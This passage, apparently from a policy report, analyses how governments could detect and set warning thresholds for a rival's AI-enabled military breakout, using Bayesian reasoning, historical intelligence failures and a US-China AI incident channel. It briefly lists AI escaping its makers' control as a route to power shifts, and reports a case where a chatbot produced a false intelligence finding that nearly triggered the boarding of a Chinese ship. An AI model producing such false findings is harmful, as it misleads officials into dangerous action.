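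Later signals can also share an innocent explanation. A state rearming for ordinary reasons will design new weapons and then build factories for them. If that possibility reduced the fourth ratio from 10 to 3, the probability after four stages would fall from 92 percent to 78 percent, or to 63 percent if the second ratio were also 1.2. The evidence is therefore strongest when no single innocent explanation accounts for all the signs.

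### How the method has performed

The CIA tried Bayes' rule during a real crisis in 1969, when several intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union would soon attack China. Fisk describes the experiment in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. Six senior analysts from different offices first estimated the probability of a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities within a month, and their estimates ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged any that overlapped. If one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe and another listed a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials, these would count as one event. The analysts then judged how likely each event would be with and without an attack.

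No attack came. The method did better than five of the six analysts, because its calculated probability of an attack had always been lower than their own direct estimates, but it was always higher than the sixth analyst's. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all six were judging the same quiet month. Fisk was more confident that the method helped to explain disagreements. It recorded, for example, that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another saw it as a profound sign that there would be no war. Such differences usually went unrecorded.

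Later CIA reports on the Middle East had a similar limitation. Schweitzer acknowledges in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that they had mostly predicted non-events, and someone who always predicted peace would also have been right in those months. He also gives an example of a sign that is likely whether or not an attack is coming. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria at 10 percent, and then Israel's finance minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 percent likely if an attack is coming and 80 percent likely if not, so the probability of an attack rises only to 12 percent. A rival's new frontier model is roughly this kind of evidence, since one is likely to appear with or without a military breakout.

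Grabo reports two tests of the method on past crises in which the feared event happened. For Korea, by mid-November 1950, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention. For Cuba, in mid-September 1962, it gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles, but the odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the United States discovered the missiles. Grabo is wary of such tests because nobody can recreate the confusion and pressure of the time. She thinks the exact figure matters less than the discipline of examining each piece of evidence against every explanation.

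Schweitzer warns that when information is sparse, the result depends heavily on each item, and the five-stage example has only five signals. Its figures of 54 and 36 percent should not be treated as measurements, but the example is still useful because the gap between them shows how much the result depends on whether the early signals are separate evidence.

### The case for watching research first

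The best reason to concentrate on automated research is that the later stages might be too short to give useful warning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning, which it calls the dominance doctrine, without endorsing it. According to this doctrine, the feedback loop of automated research keeps widening even a small lead, and if chips or energy run short, AI may help to design better chips. The leader then uses its AI to invent and operate weapons that could neutralise every opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk. A government that waits for signs of conversion would therefore act too late to avoid defeat.

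Suppose automated research makes every later stage five times as fast. In the invented example, the lead time of the research signal falls from 30 months to 6. The conversion signal then gives 4 months of warning, production 2 months, and training and deployment about 18 days. A government that needs five months to respond would have to act on the research signal, even though that signal's ratio is 2.5 at best.

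This is a strong argument about timing, but it doesn't make the signal more reliable. In the 1,000 imaginary cases, 190 of the 215 research alarms were false, and half of the real breakouts gave no research signal. Anyone who accepts the argument should want much better information about what happens inside a rival's laboratories, because watching the present signs more anxiously would mostly produce more false alarms.

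### The case for watching conversion first

CNAS argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because attempts to apply it could cost too much or fail. A rival could therefore develop AGI first but gain little military power from it, at least for a while.

CNAS also lists five ways AGI could alter the balance of power: new military capabilities, faster economic growth, control over information, AI that escapes its makers' control, and political upheaval. Signs of automated research fit all five equally well. A missile design or a cyber unit testing a new model points to military capabilities in particular, so conversion has a much higher likelihood ratio in the example.

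Other writers support parts of this case. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if its applications are transparent and part of military capabilities. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks. If he is right, such a strike would be among the least likely military uses of AGI to work, although it is one of the most feared.

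CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, and its argument shows that conversion can fail but not how often it would. If CNAS is right about the importance of conversion, a research lead doesn't prove a military one. Research is still worth tracking, however, and CNAS itself recommends that the US government track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models.

### Where the two cases part

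The main disagreement is about speed. The case for watching the research stage first depends on automated research accelerating design, testing and manufacturing as well as AI itself. If it accelerates only the work done on computers, then flight testing and preparing machine tools and crews will still take time, and a signal from the conversion stage can arrive early enough.

The two sides also assume different things about secrecy. Watching research works only if outsiders can see enough of what laboratories do. They can learn something from a company's customers, investors and employees who change jobs, but the decisive work happens on the company's own computers. Watching conversion requires military projects to leave traces outside secret institutes. A new missile eventually has to be flight-tested, but a cyber weapon may never leave a closed network before its first use.

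The last difference concerns how quickly armed forces adopt new capabilities. A government can wait for better evidence if adoption takes years, but waiting is dangerous if a new model works in existing equipment or if fear makes a rival adapt as quickly as Ukraine has.

These assumptions can be true of one weapon and false of another, so a government could sensibly watch the research stage first for cyber operations and the conversion stage first for submarines, even when watching a single rival.

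### What a rival can hide or fake

Concealment lowers an indicator's hit rate, and bluff raises its false-alarm rate. Both push the likelihood ratio towards 1. The most useful indicators are therefore those that a rival would find hard to hide or fake.

Large computing sites are hard to hide, though less so each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts and that chips' computing performance per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same work would need about 32 megawatts after three years. Smaller sites are much harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 1,000 of these chips draw about one megawatt, and outsiders cannot distinguish that power use from a large hospital's or a cold-storage warehouse's. A rival could also generate its own electricity, or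 divide the training among many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a growing problem for detection.

A hidden site is easiest to find during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 chips could operate underwater, though only under demanding conditions. Few factories make the necessary pressure vessels, and analysts can track the ships that lay power cables. A finished site is much harder to detect, although maintenance might still reveal it. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and a rival could disguise the digging as mining.

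Most rivals would not need to go to such trouble. They could instead use a cover story, which Grabo describes as an innocent explanation for visible activity. In 1968 the Soviet Union described its mobilisation against Czechoslovakia as a series of exercises, with partial success. A data centre with paying customers would have an innocent explanation that was true, and military engineers could still use some of its computers.

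Her advice for seeing through deception was "Keep your eyes on the hardware", because a state cannot launch a great military operation without moving its forces. Even authentic documents are less trustworthy. A Japanese navy war plan of 5 November 1941 accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but left out Pearl Harbor, because the navy gave that part of the order only orally. A genuine list of a rival's AI projects might similarly omit the important one.

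Physical signs are also expensive to fake. A rival can put mock-ups in a parade, but running a missile factory for months or sending crews through a long training course just for show would take a great deal of money. False statements are easier to make. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of a policy exercise, participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, including claims by an American company seeking government support. Published models fall somewhere in between, since they show that a rival has at least that capability, though it may be holding back a better model.

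Bluffing weakens the strongest signals most. Suppose a rival with no breakout under way fakes each sign in 10 percent of the cases where it would not otherwise have appeared. For a frontier model, the false-alarm rate rises from 60 to 64 percent and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.4. For conversion, the false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 19 percent and the ratio falls from 6 to about 3.2. A single striking report about a secret weapon should therefore count for less than several routine reports from different kinds of source.

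Analysts can also be too suspicious of reports. Zlotnick points out that they judge a report's accuracy partly by whether they already believe what it implies. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba had a reason to dismiss the refugees who reported seeing them. Analysts should therefore judge whether a source was in a position to know before judging whether the story is plausible.

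### Why silence is ambiguous

A missing sign can mean that the rival is doing nothing or that it is hiding its work well. An analyst who knows how visible the sign would be can use Bayes' rule to account for both possibilities. In the invented example, analysts see no conversion in 40 percent of breakouts and 90 percent of other cases, so the likelihood ratio for seeing none is 40/90, or about 0.44. If no sign of conversion appears after the first two signals, the probability of a breakout falls from 16 to 8 percent. But if the rival is so secretive that analysts would notice conversion in only 20 percent of breakouts, the ratio is 80/90 and the probability falls only to 15 percent.

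Fisk gives an example of how the absence of an event can be evidence. An analyst who noticed that the Soviet Union had not called up its reserves might have lowered his estimate of the chance of war, because a large call-up would have been hard to miss. Schweitzer's team sometimes added a question to its list about how likely analysts would be to see only the listed events if each hypothesis were true. Without such a question, the calculation tends to leave out the absence of evidence, a weakness in the method that worried Grabo.

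Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states reveal secret capabilities to gain political advantage and conceal them to keep them effective in war. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if their opponent may not be able to counter it. By that logic, they have less reason to reveal a flaw in an enemy's software, because the enemy can often repair it. Analysts should therefore expect silence about the best cyber weapons and infer very little from it.

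Hardware can also stay secret if there is little of it. The US Air Force operated the F-117 stealth aircraft, one of the case studies in Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, for about five years before publicly acknowledging it in 1988. An indicator list limited to large factories and crowded training schools could miss a small force in a remote place.

### Slow hardware, fast hardware and software

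If a rival needs new hardware and its later stages still take years, conversion gives the earliest reliable signal. Several new designs reaching tests unusually quickly would be much better evidence than a strong model, and would still leave time to respond. Signs of automated research should lead analysts to look harder for conversion, and new production lines could then confirm it. If the second ratio in the example is 1.2, production raises the probability from 36 to 85 percent with 10 months left.

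If AI greatly speeds up the design and production of hardware, that confirmation may come too late. If every later stage were five times as fast, the government could act at 36 percent with four months left or at 85 percent with two months left. The earliest usable signal would then be automated research together with the first good sign of conversion, such as orders for machine tools before a design is finished. Analysts would use the evidence of automated research mainly to judge how little time they may have. It would still be weak evidence of whether the rival intends to build weapons.

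For a software-only capability, no stage is likely to give a signal that is both early and reliable. There is no factory to find, and conversion may take place on a closed network, so analysts could detect it far less often than they would for a missile. If they would notice it in 20 percent of breakouts and 10 percent of other cases, signals from the first three stages would raise the probability of a breakout from 5 percent to only about 16 percent, again with a second ratio of 1.2. The most informative signs would probably be a model's results on unpublished hacking tests and repeated contact between its developer and a military cyber unit. A government may still decide to strengthen its defences at 16 percent, since that choice depends on the harm a false alarm would do as well as the likelihood of a breakout.

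## Where to set warning thresholds

A warning threshold is the probability of a breakout at which a government issues a warning or begins a particular response. To set one, the government has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed warning, then check that enough time would remain to respond. If a breakout looks 16 percent likely, a government might sensibly order more satellite photographs, but bombing a data centre would be reckless. Bombing needs much stronger evidence because a mistake would do far more harm.

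### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability of a breakout. A government that responds when there is no breakout pays F, the cost of a false alarm. A government that does nothing during a real breakout pays M, the cost of a missed warning, meaning the harm that the response would have prevented. On average, responding costs (1 − *p*) × F and doing nothing costs *p* × M. Responding is the better choice when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, which rearranges to:

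*p* > F/(F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false alarm (F) to the harm from a missed warning (M), so nobody has to put a figure on the harm from losing a war. Officials need to judge how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed warning. If the answer is four, F:M is 1:4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent.

Each response has its own ratio and therefore its own threshold. The table applies three invented ratios to the invented five-stage example, in which signs from successive stages raise the probability of a breakout from a base rate of 5 percent.

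| Response | F:M | Threshold | First stage above the threshold | Probability at that stage | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligence collection | 1:15 | 6% | Frontier model capability | 7% | 36 months |
| Defensive investment | 1:4 | 20% | Conversion | 54% | 20 months |
| Drastic coercive action | 2:1 | 67% | Production retooling | 92% | 10 months |

A false alarm that leads only to more intelligence collection wastes some analysts' time and satellite passes. Defensive investment, such as rebuilding military networks or buying air defences, can cost billions, but much of it would be useful against other threats. Drastic coercive action, such as sabotage or a blockade, could start a war with a rival that had no breakout under way. Coercive action also prevents less additional harm if the government has already invested in defence. For both reasons, a false alarm that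 leads to coercive action could do twice as much harm as a missed warning.

The stages in the table change little if the early signals overlap. If a frontier model makes automated research likely anyway, the probability is 36 percent after conversion and 85 percent after production, both still above the relevant thresholds. But if ordinary rearmament could also explain the new factories, the probability after production is only 63 percent, and coercive action would have to wait for signs of training and deployment, when three months would remain.

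The lowest threshold is the most sensitive to the assumed base rate, because the base rate is already close to it. An analyst who started from 7 percent instead of 5 would recommend collecting more intelligence before seeing any evidence. In practice, a government with a capable rival should collect intelligence on the rival's military AI all the time.

M is the hardest number to judge. Someone who believes that a missed breakout would mean permanent subjugation might set F:M at 1 to 1,000, which puts the threshold at 0.1 percent and justifies almost any response to almost any rival. Sarma and colleagues warn that such arguments from asymmetric harms can justify nearly unlimited precautionary spending. The harms of overreacting are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear, and some, such as the inventions researchers never pursued because of a hasty restriction,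 can't be counted. F could also be enormous for drastic action, since sabotage might lead to a nuclear war that the rival had never intended.

### Leaving enough time to respond

Crossing the threshold is of little use if the response takes longer than the time remaining. Suppose a defensive programme has a threshold of 20 percent and takes 24 months. In the example, the probability first passes 20 percent at the conversion stage, 20 months before the rival fields its force, so the programme finishes four months too late. Starting it one stage earlier, at automated research, would leave six months to spare, but the probability at that stage is only 16 percent.

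Better intelligence could solve this. The sign of automated research has a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. If analysts could cut the false-alarm rate to 15 percent, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, and the probability of a breakout after two stages would be about 21 percent. The government could then start its programme with 30 months left, ten months earlier than without the improvement. This is also a reason to pay for more intelligence collection at the first stage, when a breakout still looks unlikely.

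The improvement would have to be much larger if the first two signals overlap. With the rates used earlier for rivals that already have a frontier model, signs of automated research appear in 54 percent of breakouts and 45 percent of other cases. Analysts would have to reduce the second figure to about 17 percent for the probability to reach the threshold. They could probably do that only with sources inside the rival's laboratories.

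The government could also divide the programme. Suppose the first six months are spent on planning, design and contracts, with an F:M of 1:9. The threshold for this part is 10 percent, so the government can begin it at the second stage. When signs of conversion appeared, it would have 20 months to complete the remaining 18 months of work. However, it would more often pay for plans it never used.

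A programme that finishes late can still prevent some harm. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning success is a matter of degree, and that calling every case a success or a failure overlooks warnings that reduce a threat without removing it. If finishing four months late halved the harm the programme prevented, F:M would change from 1:4 to 1:2 and the threshold would rise to 33 percent, so the programme would still be worth starting at 54 percent.

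The formula compares responding now with never responding, but a government can often postpone its choice, and waiting may be better when there is time to spare. If a response takes only six months, the government can wait for signs of production, which appear with ten months left, and avoid responding to many false alarms. It should still decide in advance when to stop waiting, because in this example 20 percent of breakouts show no sign of production.

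### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in one year may not be tolerable over a decade. If a warning system has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. To bring the ten-year chance below 10 percent, the annual chance would have to be about 1 percent. These figures assume that the years are independent, but false alarms would probably cluster, since one boom in commercial AI could set off several.

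If breakouts are rare, most warnings will be false even when the warning system works fairly well. Suppose a breakout has a 1 percent chance of beginning in any year and the system detects 80 percent of them. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent a year, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct warning. A government that considers a missed breakout 15 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation could accept this if each warning led only to more intelligence collection. It could not accept that many false alarms if each one led to a blockade.

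### What false alarms have cost

The best-known American false alarm about a rival's technology is the missile gap. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. In a national intelligence estimate of August 1958, US analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of the first photographic satellites, US intelligence had reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

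The estimate of 500 described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to, but many people took it as a forecast. The later correction did not undo the effects. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the gap was only one of the reasons. Many historians think that American superiority helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles to Cuba in 1962. If so, the false alarm contributed to a much more dangerous crisis.

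The Soviet warning system produced misleading evidence of what NATO was doing. In 1981 the KGB began RYaN, an intelligence programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, which later used the long list of indicators described above. Its officers in London had orders to watch for late-night lights at the Ministry of Defence and for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

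In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer, to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war, but the case shows how a long indicator list can strengthen an existing fear, particularly if collectors report only what matches the list. Collectors using a breakout list should therefore also report ordinary activity and expected signs that failed to appear.

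AI can now cause false alarms as well as be the subject of them. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest during that year's war with Iran. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced a false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

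Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war. CNN had four sources for the episode but could not establish what the ship was carrying. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the attention given to speculative AI catastrophes with the lack of interest in this incident.

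Boarding another nuclear power's ship is close to the coercive end of the scale, so it should require a high probability. But a polished report in a familiar format can make a single error look like an agency's settled judgement. A government could reduce this danger by requiring someone outside the original team to read the raw intelligence before any response above a certain level. That check would use up some of the lead time.

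### Whether repeated false alarms reduce response

Most research on this question concerns the weather. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where recent false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. The natural explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, but the study did not observe what people did.

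Studies of other hazards have found weaker effects. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. The first had led to evacuation orders that proved unnecessary for many of them, but this false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn gave volunteers advice on whether to treat roads against ice and asked them to decide. People trusted and followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but a modest reduction in false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

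These results only partly apply to officials. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a breakout warning might remain unresolved for years, and officials could lose faith in one that was merely early. Even so, the experiment on icy roads supports giving officials a probability. If analysts say that a breakout is 20 percent likely and none occurs, they have not obviously been wrong, whereas a flat prediction of one would look like a mistake.

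A rival can also produce false alarms deliberately. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Egypt held yearly exercises that simulated an invasion across the Suez Canal. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that these accustomed Israeli intelligence to seeing troops gather there. An exercise held every year, whether or not a war is coming, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In May 1973, Israel mobilised part of its forces when an attack seemed possible, but none came. This strengthened the position of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely.

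A rival preparing an AI breakout could hold a large cyber exercise every autumn so that its preparations look routine. Analysts would then have to look for differences from earlier exercises, such as units that stayed behind afterwards.

### Why no threshold removes both errors

The October attack shows the danger of waiting for certainty. Israel expected 48 hours of clear warning, enough to call up its reserves. According to Copple, its intelligence services relied on an informal checklist known as "the Concept" and assumed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack deep inside Egypt. Zeira watched the Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign.

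Egypt had decided not to begin with an air attack, because Israel's air defences were too strong. It planned a ground attack across the canal and, two days before the war, sent another misleading signal by releasing reservists from the exercise. Israel's military leaders understood what was happening only on 5 October. They had planned to call up reserves at least two days before a war, but they called up some of them only the next morning, the day of the attack. Their threshold was too high to give them the time they needed, and their checklist described a different attack from the one Egypt planned.

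Commanders at Pearl Harbor received a general warning ten days before the 1941 attack. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported approaching aircraft at 7:02, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers. Copple thinks the two senior commanders in Hawaii had enough evidence to act but waited for clearer evidence. She recommends that the armed forces make plans that begin with ambiguous warning. This fits a graded system, in which minor steps require only weak evidence.

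With a lower threshold, a warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and those alarms make people less responsive to the next warning. The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that reforms usually exchange one kind of error for another. Adding reviewers may catch mistakes but also delays the warning.

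The five-stage example illustrates the tradeoff. Of its 1,000 imaginary cases, 50 are breakouts. We assume here that the conversion and production signals are independent among the breakouts and among the other cases.

| Rule for issuing a warning | Missed breakouts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion or production is seen | 4 | 163 |
| Conversion is seen | 20 | 95 |
| Both are seen | 26 | 8 |

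No row is best in both columns, so to choose one, a government has to decide how bad each error would be relative to the other, which the ratio F:M expresses. Better indicators could reduce both numbers, but not to zero, because some rivals will hide well and some harmless programmes will look dangerous.

Betts also thought that policymakers' beliefs had caused more failures than poor collection or analysis. Copple's account of Ukraine in 2022 is consistent with this. American and British intelligence warned of the Russian invasion three months ahead, but Germany and France were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Ikani would score the analysis, the communication and leaders' willingness to listen separately in such a case. A threshold can make leaders more willing to listen if they agree to it before the crisis, though nothing forces them to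 keep to it.

### Fixed triggers or judgement

A fixed trigger commits a government in advance to a specific response if a given indicator appears. This saves time and makes it harder for officials to explain the evidence away. It also lets allies prepare, and a rival that knows of the trigger may avoid setting it off.

Sarma and colleagues object to such automatic "trip wires" partly because no single milestone has changed policy dramatically, even though models have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years. They add that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. In their view, indicators are useful because they give officials a shared vocabulary and a structure for continuing assessment.

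Their evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because no rule obliged anyone to reconsider it. The signs of DeepSeek's rise were public for more than a year, but officials had no set date for deciding what those signs meant. Sarma and colleagues seem to recognise this, since their two triggers call for reassessing plans.

Their objection is strongest for drastic action. In the example, the probability of a breakout after signs of automated research is 16 percent. If a government treated those signs as a red line and responded with sabotage, then in about five cases out of six it would be attacking a rival that had no breakout under way. Under the formula, sabotage would be warranted only if missing a breakout did more than five times as much harm as an unjustified attack. Fully autonomous research, the red line that advocates of sabotage propose,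 would be stronger evidence of a breakout but harder to confirm.

RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercises suggest how far officials might disagree even when they have the same evidence. In each of six runs, participants advised an imaginary president after US intelligence reported that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second part of the scenario, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

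Participants who expected the first state with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though it would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. How much time participants thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. In the formula's terms, they disagreed about M, F and lead time. If one adviser sets F:M at 1:4 and another at 2:1, a 54 percent probability of breakout is enough for the first to act but not the second. More evidence on the probability might eventually bring them together, but they would agree sooner by discussing F and M.

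The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. They were asking for a better estimate of M, which an indicator list does not provide. Because the participants knew the crisis was imaginary, the exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do.

People can use the same warning term without agreeing on what it means. Copple describes a military planning session at which officers agreed to define "unambiguous warning" and were no closer to a definition after more than 90 minutes. Putting numbers on the term would have shown how far apart they were, though it would not have settled their argument.

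A reasonable compromise is to make minor responses automatic and leave major ones to judgement. Signs of a frontier model or automated research could automatically trigger more intelligence collection and a review of defensive plans within, say, 30 days. For defensive investment, the trigger could require ministers to decide whether to invest and to record their reasons. Coercive action should have no automatic trigger. Analysts should estimate the probability, but the ratio F:M is a political judgement, so elected leaders or their appointees should set it before a crisis, when nobody yet knows which ratio would be convenient.

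### When a warning provokes the rival

A response can make a breakout more likely if the rival sees it as a threat. If defensive investment has an F:M of 1:4, but a frightened rival's reaction would double the harm from a false alarm, the ratio becomes 2:4 and the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. If the harm tripled, the threshold would be 43 percent. The stronger version of the evidence at the conversion stage, at 54 percent, would still exceed that threshold, but the version with overlapping signals, at 36 percent, would not.

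Chinese military researchers already fear an American breakout. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In some of them, researchers warn that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles before China could use them. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The studies are evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about, but not of what American systems can do.

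China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and many forecasts put the total at about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. A smaller force is more vulnerable to a surprise attack that destroys most of it. China has spread its missiles out, built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and, in July, tested a long-range missile from a submarine. These steps make sense for a government that fears a first strike, but American analysts could also read them as preparations for a more aggressive policy. If the United States then built better AI systems for tracking missiles, Chinese researchers would have more reason to be afraid.

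A government should therefore prefer defences that don't threaten the rival's ability to retaliate. Repairing software, keeping offline backups and dispersing aircraft all reduce the harm from a breakout without putting Chinese missiles at greater risk. A programme to find mobile missile launchers has a much larger F, even if officials describe it as defensive. The government can also warn network operators in a confidential report, which gives the rival less reason to react than a speech announcing that the rival is about to seize a decisive advantage.

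### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for serious AI incidents. The White House announced the channel after a summit, along with a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words. The main difference was that the American text used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

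The channel could help most when an event looks like an attack and time is very short. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports the views of US and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks. They think that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Nobody could update a list of indicators in that time. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals including red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

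The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he wanted the US and China to be able to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the planned channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had found in September that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify.

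The channel therefore needs warning thresholds of its own. If the two sides report every malfunction, the people receiving the reports may stop paying attention, and if they report only catastrophes, the first message may come too late. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps.

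Even a well-run channel would help less with breakout warning than with accidents. A government that has lost control of a model has a strong reason to say so, because it could face retaliation if it stayed silent. But a government has a strong reason to deny preparing a breakout whether or not it is preparing one. Its denial would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, unless it came with something that a government preparing a breakout would be reluctant to offer, such as permission to inspect the site that had caused the alarm.
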